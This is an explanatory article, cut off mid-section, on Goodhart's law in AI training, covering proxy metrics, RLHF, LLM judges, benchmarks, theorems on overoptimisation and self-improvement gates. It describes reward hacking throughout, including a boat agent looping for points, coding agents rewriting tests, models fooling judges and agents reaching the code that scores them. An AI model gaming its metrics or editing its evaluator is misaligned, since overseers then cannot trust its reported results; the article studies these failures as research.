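# Goodhart's Law in AI Training: How Metrics Diverge from Intended Objectives

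## Metrics, goals and Goodhart's law in AI training

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It comes from monetary economics and applies to artificial intelligence because developers build AI systems by raising scores. A system's intended objective is what developers or users want from it, which they usually cannot measure directly. Developers therefore train and select systems using a proxy metric, a score they can compute that stands in for the objective. The proxy metric and performance on the intended objective often rise together for a while. They diverge when further increases in the proxy metric improve that performance less than before, do not improve it, or reduce it.

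*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at OpenAI in December 2016, describes a well-known early case in AI. An agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly and assumed that the game's points would reflect racing, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

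DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later used the boat to illustrate a problem with "reward shaping", the practice of adding small rewards on the way to a goal. The added rewards can change which strategy is best. They don't if they are "potential-based", which means roughly that an agent gains reward for reaching a more promising position and loses the same amount on leaving it, so a circular route adds nothing overall. The CoastRunners targets were not potential-based, because the boat could earn reward from them again on every lap.

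### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks were starting to steer the quantity of money to control inflation. That policy needed a stable relationship between money, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart had estimated one for Britain, and it broke down within a couple of years. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the worst failure almost always concerned the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its indicator. He put this observation in what he called a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. In its usual wording, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

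In his encyclopedia entry on the subject, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he concedes that he based the remark on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that have set a target also want to show they have met it, and may bend their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the auditing of British universities and drew on an earlier rewording by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's version is much broader than Goodhart's, which concerned a correlation that policymakers try to exploit. Hers covers any measure and any target, and taken literally, it means that no measure stays good once it becomes a target.

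At around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim, that using a measure to make decisions can harm the goal itself. Neither version of Goodhart's law claims this, since a central bank could lose a useful indicator without inflation getting any worse. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores stopped being evidence of learning, and pupils spent time drilling answers in lessons that might have taught them something.

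### Four ways for a metric to fail

These laws describe an outcome but not how it comes about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. All of them depend on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process searches for or selects whatever scores highest.

The simplest type is regressional. Suppose the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. Picking the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero, the expected value of G for an item with score M is M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)), so with equal variances, half of a winner's lead over the average is luck, on average. A developer who keeps the best-scoring of a hundred training runs should expect it to do somewhat worse on a fresh test. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable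 for any inexact metric. In this simple model it is also fairly benign, since the winner is still better on average than the runs it beat.

Extremal failure is more serious. A relationship between a metric and its goal that held in ordinary cases may not hold at the extremes, either because the metric was too simple a summary or because different rules apply there. For instance, a scoring model that learned to prefer the longer of two short answers may still reward length when the answers run to pages of padding.

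In the causal variant, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the metric and the goal. If developers notice that accurate answers tend to contain more citations and then reward citations, they may get more citations without improving accuracy.

The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, a coding agent scored on passing a set of tests may rewrite the tests. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category, along with the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Training an AI model looks much like the cobra case, because the developer supplies the incentive and the model finds the easiest way to earn the reward.

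The four often occur together, and telling them apart helps in choosing a remedy. For example, a larger or fresh test helps correct for scores that were high by chance, but it doesn't stop an agent that can edit the test.

### Where scores enter the making of a model

Developers train a large language model in several stages and use a different score at each. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a family of Chinese models, describes most of these stages.

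In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed, and training lowers this number. The intended objective is broad knowledge and skill, but the loss does not measure whether the text was true or worth imitating, so a model gets as much credit for predicting a popular falsehood as for predicting a fact. Developers compensate by choosing the training text. DeepSeek, which trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, filtered out batches of auto-generated and templated web pages.

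After pretraining, developers use rewards to shape how the model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The standard formula puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. The language model then learns to maximise

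average r − β × KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited set of answers and becomes unreliable on answers very different from them.

The intended objective of RLHF is an assistant whose answers are helpful and honest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that the reward model compresses many people's context-dependent judgements into a single number. An authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise that number if raters tended to approve of such answers. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI model, which is cheaper, but the score then inherits that model's blind spots. Clark and Amodei suggested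 in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. It might well have, but a reward model trained on human feedback is another proxy metric, and it too can diverge from the intended objective.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human opinion with a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program computes, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should). The objective is a sound solution or working software, but an answer check does not assess how the model reached the answer, and unit tests cover only the behaviour that someone wrote a test for. Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards can encourage lucky guesses and made-up reasoning, since a correct final answer receives the same reward either way. Even a perfect checker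 does not settle what to reward. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, developers may also care about style, consistency or length, and they have to decide how much each should count.

Many tasks have no answer that a program could check. For these, developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The judge assesses the output on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four major Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play data include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues. The objective is an answer that a competent reader would judge good, but the reward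 leaves out any quality the rubric omits and includes the judge's mistakes.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of those mistakes. The study trained models on medical and science questions under a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of reference models served as the gold standard, a more trusted measure used to check the proxy metric. Under the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, that model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger judge, the two scores stayed close, and HealthBench results improved up to the final checkpoint.

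So a better judge helps, but it cannot repair a rubric with gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this line of experiments, reports that even after training with a strong judge, judges that graded without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. All of these figures call for some caution, because the gold standards are themselves language models and may share the weaknesses of the judges they check. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment in which models trained under reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that fooled the gold-standard judge too.

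Benchmarks are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use them to compare versions of a model. The objective is a version that serves users well across the work they bring to it, but the score reflects only the tasks in the test. This gap can be visible within a single table of results. DeepSeek compared three of its base models on 24 benchmarks, two of which, HumanEval and BigCodeBench, test general programming. The new V4-Pro beat the older V3.2 on HumanEval, 76.8 to 62.8, but lost to it on BigCodeBench, 59.2 to 63.9. A developer who looked at only one of the two would have reached a conclusion about which model writes better code that depended on which benchmark they chose.

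Choosing between versions in this way applies optimisation pressure even if nobody trains a model on the benchmark. If a hundred versions have exactly equal ability, each with a 70% chance of getting any one of 1,000 questions right, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The best of the hundred will on average score about 73.6%, so a developer who picks it gains about 3.6 points without any improvement in ability. The same thing happens when a company tries several private variants on a public leaderboard and publishes the best.

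Real versions do differ in ability, so selection usually produces some real improvement as well. But developers usually select more than once, building each new round of versions on the data mixture or training recipe that scored best. This resembles the evolutionary selection that Manheim and Garrabrant mention as a further source of pressure. Over many rounds, these choices can fit the model to the benchmark's quirks almost as training on the benchmark would. Developers usually guard against this with a held-out evaluation, a test that the system being optimised cannot see or receive feedback from. The test protects less each time they use its results to choose a version.

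### Reward hacking and self-improvement loops

Reward hacking is a form of divergence in which a system scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the metric instead of doing the intended task. The boat in the lagoon is an example, but the lucky winner among a hundred equal versions is not, because it exploited nothing. Researchers also use related terms, such as "specification gaming" and "reward overoptimisation", and theorists have worked out formal conditions under which a proxy is unhackable.

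Wang and colleagues explain reward hacking by compression. A metric maps many different behaviours to the same score, and training then favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. They sort the results by what the model exploits:

- surface features that tend to go with good answers, such as length or flattery
- shortcuts to the answer, such as a memorised pattern with invented reasoning around it
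- weaknesses of the judge or reward model
- the surroundings in which scoring takes place, such as test files and logs

They present the list as an escalation that comes with more capable models. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but it is harder to establish that models move through it in that order. Access probably matters as much as capability, since a model without tools cannot edit test files.

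Access becomes a central issue once AI systems help build AI systems. In ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters without anyone approving each step, but people write the reward and decide whether to keep the result. In a self-improvement loop, an AI system proposes changes to itself or its successor, and the loop keeps the changes that score best. These may be changes to the training data, the training code or the harness, the code around a model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search.

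A self-improvement loop can be described by who or what proposes changes, scores them and accepts them. The scorer may be a test program, an LLM judge or a group of people. An automatic rule may accept every change that raises the score, or an engineer may read each change before accepting it. Self-improvement is fully autonomous when no person chooses the goals, checks the metric or approves the changes. A loop in which AI writes every line of code is therefore not fully autonomous if an engineer approves each change. A loop that accepts changes automatically is also not fully autonomous if people regularly check the metric against a held-out evaluation.

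*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) goes further and treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, which does the scoring, rather than of the agents that propose changes. This view is useful because researchers can identify a gap between a model's score and its quality without settling what the model intended. It also fits the rubric experiments, in which a stronger judge narrowed the gap. The agents still matter, because a more capable proposer searches harder and is more likely to find the evaluator's flaws. The two also stay separate only as long as the proposer cannot change the evaluator, and a system with permission to rewrite its own harness may be able to reach the code that computes its score.

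## Mathematical results: when raising a metric stops helping

Researchers have turned Goodhart's law into theorems, and the results depend heavily on how often a metric is wrong by a very large amount. Most of this work starts from the additive model behind regressional failure:

M = G + ξ

As before, M is the metric and G is the goal. The error ξ (xi) is everything the metric wrongly includes or omits.

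If G and ξ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the average goal among candidates that score m is m/2. A higher score therefore always means a better candidate on average, but the gain from searching harder shrinks. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this model to benchmark scores and notes that the best of N candidates leads the average by an amount that grows only in proportion to √(2 ln N) when N is large. In this model, the best of 100 candidates has an average goal of about 1.8, the best of 10,000 about 2.7 and the best of a million about 3.4.

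### Rare but large errors

The result changes if errors are rare but large. Let G be standard normal again, and let 99% of candidates have no error, so M = G. The other 1% contain an exploit that adds 10 to the metric, regardless of their quality. A developer keeps every candidate that scores at least t.

Take t = 3. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so error-free candidates above the bar make up 0.99 × 0.00135 = 0.00134 of the total. Almost every candidate with the exploit also clears the bar, since it needs only a goal of −7 or more, and these make up another 0.01. To get the average goal, the developer adds up the goals of everyone above the bar and divides by their number. For a standard normal variable, the sum over values above t equals the height of the bell curve at t, which is 0.00443 at t = 3. The exploit group adds practically nothing to the sum, because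 its members are average. So the mean goal is

(0.99 × 0.00443 + 0.01 × 0) / (0.00134 + 0.01) ≈ 0.39.

The same calculation at other bars gives these results:

| Bar on the metric | Candidates that clear it | Share of those with the exploit | Mean goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 2% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 6% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 31% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 88% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 99.7% | 0.01 |

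A developer who raised the bar from 0 to 2 would see real improvement at each step and might reasonably conclude that the metric works. Raising it further to 4 would lose nearly all of that improvement. Because every exploit here has the same size, a bar of 12 selects the better candidates within the exploit group, and the mean goal recovers to about 2.4. When there is no largest exploit, the mean goal may not recover.

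*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for heavy-tailed errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws, where that chance might be 1/x³, are the standard example, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

How much a higher bar favors good candidates depends on the tail of the error distribution. A good candidate (G = 1) can clear the same bar with an error one unit smaller than an average candidate (G = 0) needs. If the error is standard normal, the good candidate is 17 times as likely as the average one to clear a bar of 3 and 110 times as likely to clear a bar of 5. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), the good candidate is 2.7 times as likely to clear every bar. If that chance is 1/x³, the ratio falls from 3.4 at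 a bar of 3 to 2.0 at 5 and 1.4 at 10, and at a very high bar both candidates get through almost equally often.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the average goal value of the selected candidates rises and then levels off as the cutoff rises. They call this a weak Goodhart effect. When the error follows a power law, the average rises, then falls back to what it would be with no selection. Metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so raising the cutoff does harm. They call this a strong Goodhart effect.

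Raising a metric can start to do harm early. For a bounded goal with power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a metric with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe for picking roughly the top half of candidates, but no smaller group. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply only to that case. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the harm can start much later, and if that tail is heavier than the error's, the metric remains an excellent guide at the top.

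When the error is independent of the goal, the selected group is never worse on average than a random one, because a higher value of G can only help a candidate pass the cutoff. For the goal to end up below its starting point, as in Campbell's school example, the error has to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail is heaviest where G is worst. As selection tightens, the average value of G falls without limit.

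Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look more closely at dependence between goal and error. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps rising in proportion to the bar, whether or not they are correlated, a result the paper calls benign. In the second example, the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal is small, and the average goal falls towards its minimum of zero as the bar rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So when goal and error are dependent, a heavier tail is not always worse, and which candidates have the large errors matters at least as much as how heavy the tail is.

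### Unhackable proxies

The additive model treats candidates as items on a list. In reinforcement learning, the candidates are policies, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation, and training can search among infinitely many of them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A earns more than B on the proxy but less on the true reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

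The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because whenever one set of clean rooms gets more proxy reward than another, the owner values it at least as much.

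That second result holds only if the robot never chooses at random whether to clean a room. Suppose it can. Policy A cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so it earns 0.6 on both rewards. Policy B cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so it earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy is now hackable because it ranks A above B even though B has the higher true reward.

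Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces. The surfaces for the proxy and the true reward either coincide or cross, and where they cross, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds if the developer considers only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

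Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, so a developer choosing among ten finished models could in principle have one. No such proxy exists when training adjusts a policy's probabilities continuously, unless something restricts the policies that training can reach.

This theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking that holds for every possible search, but it doesn't give the probability of failure or estimate how bad a failure would be. Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even if training would never come across them. It also counts obscure policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which are harmless because a search for proxy reward is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers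 need to limit either the policies available or the amount of optimisation.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to work out when to stop optimising. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's expected reward is how far its point lies in that direction.

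In a two-dimensional example, a person walks across a walled field. The proxy rewards distance north, while the true reward measures distance in a direction 60° east of north. Each unit walked north gains 1 unit of proxy reward and cos 60° = 0.5 units of true reward. When the walker reaches a wall that runs north-west, the best way to keep gaining proxy reward is to follow it. Each unit walked along the wall gains 0.71 units of proxy reward but loses 0.26 units of true reward.

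Training behaves in roughly the same way. If the angle between the two rewards is under 90°, the first straight part of the path improves both. The path bends at each face of the polytope it reaches, and after some bend it may start to reduce the true reward. Each bend also lowers the proxy gain per unit of distance, because it turns the path further from the proxy's direction. This explains why the risk grows with optimisation pressure and is smaller when the two rewards are close.

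To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, at many levels of optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because they generated the rewards at random, this figure can't be used to estimate the rate in commercial training. The experiments show, however, that the effect can occur without a clever agent or an obvious loophole.

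Their stopping rule follows from the geometry. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. After that, the reward under at least one function within angle θ of the proxy would start to fall. In the field example, θ is 60° and sin θ is 0.87. Walking north gains 1 per unit and following the wall gains 0.71, so under the rule the walker stops at the wall.

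The rule prevented a fall in all of their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops when any reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still be rising. The guarantee also holds only if θ, the developer's bound on the angle, isn't too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a costly measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement, so the rule reduces the need for such judgement but doesn't remove it.

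### Why a KL penalty can fail

RLHF instead restrains optimisation with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty offers no protection in the worst case if the reward has a heavy tail. For any target level of reward and any KL limit above zero, there is a policy that reaches the target while staying within the limit.

Suppose that the starting model's answers earn a reward above x with probability 1/x³. A new model answers as before 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% it gives an answer with a reward above 1,000. Its average reward rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. Another model answers as before except once in 100,000 times, when it gives an answer with a reward above 1,000,000. Its average reward also rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Rarer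 and more extreme exploits can produce the same gain with less KL divergence, so a tighter KL limit doesn't rule them out.

This trick stops working when the reward distribution has lighter tails. If the chance of a reward above x is e^(−x), both versions have a KL divergence of about 10 from the starting model. If rewards are standard normal, the first version alone has a KL divergence of about 5,000, because the starting model would almost never produce such an answer.

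If the extreme rewards come from error, the reward can grow without limit while users get almost no benefit. The new model answers almost every question as it did before. Kwa and colleagues show that when the goal itself has a light tail, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero cannot be much better on the goal than the starting model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although performance on the goal stays about the same and does not collapse.

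They also prove a more reassuring result. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, then the best policy under a KL penalty can reach any level of the goal as the penalty weakens. Without independence, this can fail even when the error has a light tail. In one of their counterexamples, the goal G is standard normal, and only mediocre candidates, those with G between −1 and 1, have any error. Their error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. When the selection threshold is high enough, almost every candidate that passes comes from this mediocre group, so the average goal value cannot rise much above 1, however hard the developer selects.

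The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which would allow real improvement. The later paper *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalised learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

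*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which can close this particular gap because it gives more weight to answers whose probability has increased many times over. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the model that gives an extreme answer 1% of the time and about 18.4 for the one that does so once in 100,000 times, so the rarer exploit now gets the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the reward finite for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than power laws. In their experiments, the limit also kept the proxy closer to a gold standard than a KL limit did, though they created the heavy tails and the attacks on the reward themselves.

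Neither penalty makes the reward more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the model can move but does not correct the reward the model is trained to maximize. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models drops the KL penalty. Theorems about the penalty do not directly apply to those models.

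### From possible harm to a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They hold that some error between metric and goal is certain, for two reasons. Training never satisfies its stated objective exactly, because models have finite size, data are limited and the search for good parameters is imperfect. The stated objective also never captures everything the developer wants. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems, a heavy-tailed error can make further optimisation harmful. Nobody can work out in advance the tail of the error or the point where harm begins, because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula. Maier, Maier and David conclude that the strong Goodhart effect is a "plausible default".

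The two premises are hard to dispute, but they establish only that the error is not zero. The normal model at the start of this section also has an error, and in that model more optimisation always helps. Moving from an unknown tail to a probably harmful one requires a judgement about complex goals. Maier and colleagues support this judgement by arguing that a proxy leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. This is reasonable, but it is not part of any theorem. To get from a strong Goodhart effect to loss of control over AI systems, they also assume that capable agents tend to seek resources and resist correction whatever their goals.

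Many training scores have an upper limit, but that doesn't limit the error. A test suite that returns pass or fail can't produce a reward of 1,000, and Kwa and colleagues agree that their construction doesn't work when the reward is bounded. But suppose a coding agent passes every test and also deletes a customer's records. It scores 1 on the metric and does enormous harm, so the error, M − G, is enormous too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that when the metric has no long tail, the error's upper tail is essentially the goal's lower tail. The severity of the possible outcomes may then matter more than the details of the metric.

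### Automatic gates in self-improvement loops

A self-improvement loop adds the problem of deciding which changes to accept in each round. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study loops in which an automatic gate makes that decision. The gate can be any program that always finishes and answers yes or no, whether it is a reward model, a test suite or an AI reviewer. They want the gate to be sound, meaning it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that is.

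No gate that decides whether to replace an agent can accept every improvement and reject every other change if the programs it evaluates may run for any length of time. The proof starts with an agent that fails a certain task. Its proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, which is possible by a classical theorem of computability, then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a change that is no improvement or rejects a real improvement.

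The gate still fails if it chooses at random or if its code is hidden. A proposer that cannot see the code may be unable to build the program that causes the failure, but that program still exists. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for a search that only has to find one improvement among the proposals.

Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate would accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement, but it would miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem is therefore compatible with self-improvement that works well but misses opportunities.

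Practical loops also have time limits and consider a finite number of proposals, so the impossibility no longer holds. The gate can run every proposal up to the time limit and accept one that scores higher. It will then be sound and complete, but only for the score under the time limit.

Moser and colleagues then show that this guarantee may be of little use over several rounds. In their example, an agent solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one slow task but makes it fail another slow one, so the measured score rises by 1 and the true score falls by 1. After five updates, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, and both scores are 5.

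Each update in this chain replaces slow correct work, which the gate cannot detect, with fast correct work on fewer tasks. The chain involves no deception or self-reference. A test with a longer time limit would immediately reveal the loss of slow correct work, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one periodically.

This result bears more directly on real self-improvement loops than the impossibility theorem does, because real loops have limits of this kind. But it is an existence proof, so it does not show how often an AI system would propose such trades. It also leaves open how fast the losses could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests. The theorems do not compare automatic gates with human ones, because they do not cover gates that consult a person, who is not a program of the kind they describe. People may catch losses that an automatic gate misses, but that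 has to be shown by other means.

### The tail of a real reward model

The theorems give conditions under which raising a metric can stop helping or do harm, but they can't show whether a particular reward model meets those conditions. Kwa and colleagues tried to check this for two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards for the random strings were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

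They also searched for strings that would earn extreme rewards from Starling. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The heavy-tail theorem needs the opposite, a large gain in reward at a small KL divergence.

This evidence favours light tails in those two models, but sampling can easily miss rare events. In the worked example with the +10 exploit, a developer who examined 100 random candidates would have a 37% chance of seeing no exploit. A directed search does better, but Kwa and colleagues could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. They also measured the tail of the reward, whereas the theorems concern the tail of the error, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove a light-tailed error.

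In experiments with other reward models, performance on the goal fell under heavy optimisation, which light-tailed, independent error would not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the goal, so that whatever earns an undeserved reward also tends to make an answer worse. Heavy-tailed error in those reward models could also explain the fall. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure the error, which requires a setting where they know the goal.

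## Controlled experiments in which the true objective is known

Researchers usually create a known objective by treating a strong model's scores as the truth. This gold model compares pairs of answers, and the researchers use its choices to train a weaker reward model, the proxy. They then optimise a language model for high proxy scores and, at intervals, score its answers with the gold model too. The gold scores play no part in the optimisation, so plotting both scores together shows where the proxy stops being a reliable measure of the objective.

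These experiments use a model instead of human raters mainly because fitting a reliable curve takes far more comparisons than most research groups could pay people to make.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies were reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained the proxies on 90,000 of them. In most experiments, they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to produce answers with high proxy scores.

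With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores zero. α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

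For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of about 0.83. The score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, or about 147 answers. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, and the whole gain is gone at d = 4, or about 24 million. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few answers. The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only the proxy will not see the peak.

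The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so equal values of d do not represent equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

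Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. They attribute the fall in the true score mostly to extremal failure, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those in the proxy's training data.

Later papers found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on the scores of an LLM judge with a rubric and checked them with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points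 from its peak while the training judge's score kept improving.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), however, found no rise and fall in best-of-n selection with up to 256 answers, and then used reinforcement learning to look for one. Selecting the best of 256 answers only reaches d = 2.1, where the true score would still be rising with a proxy slightly better than the one in the worked example.

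### Abrupt drops in more capable agents

Gao's smooth curves suggest that developers could predict the peak and stop near it, but earlier experiments with simpler agents give reason for caution. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote the true reward themselves, so they could calculate it exactly, and varied the agent's capability, mostly by changing the size of its neural network.

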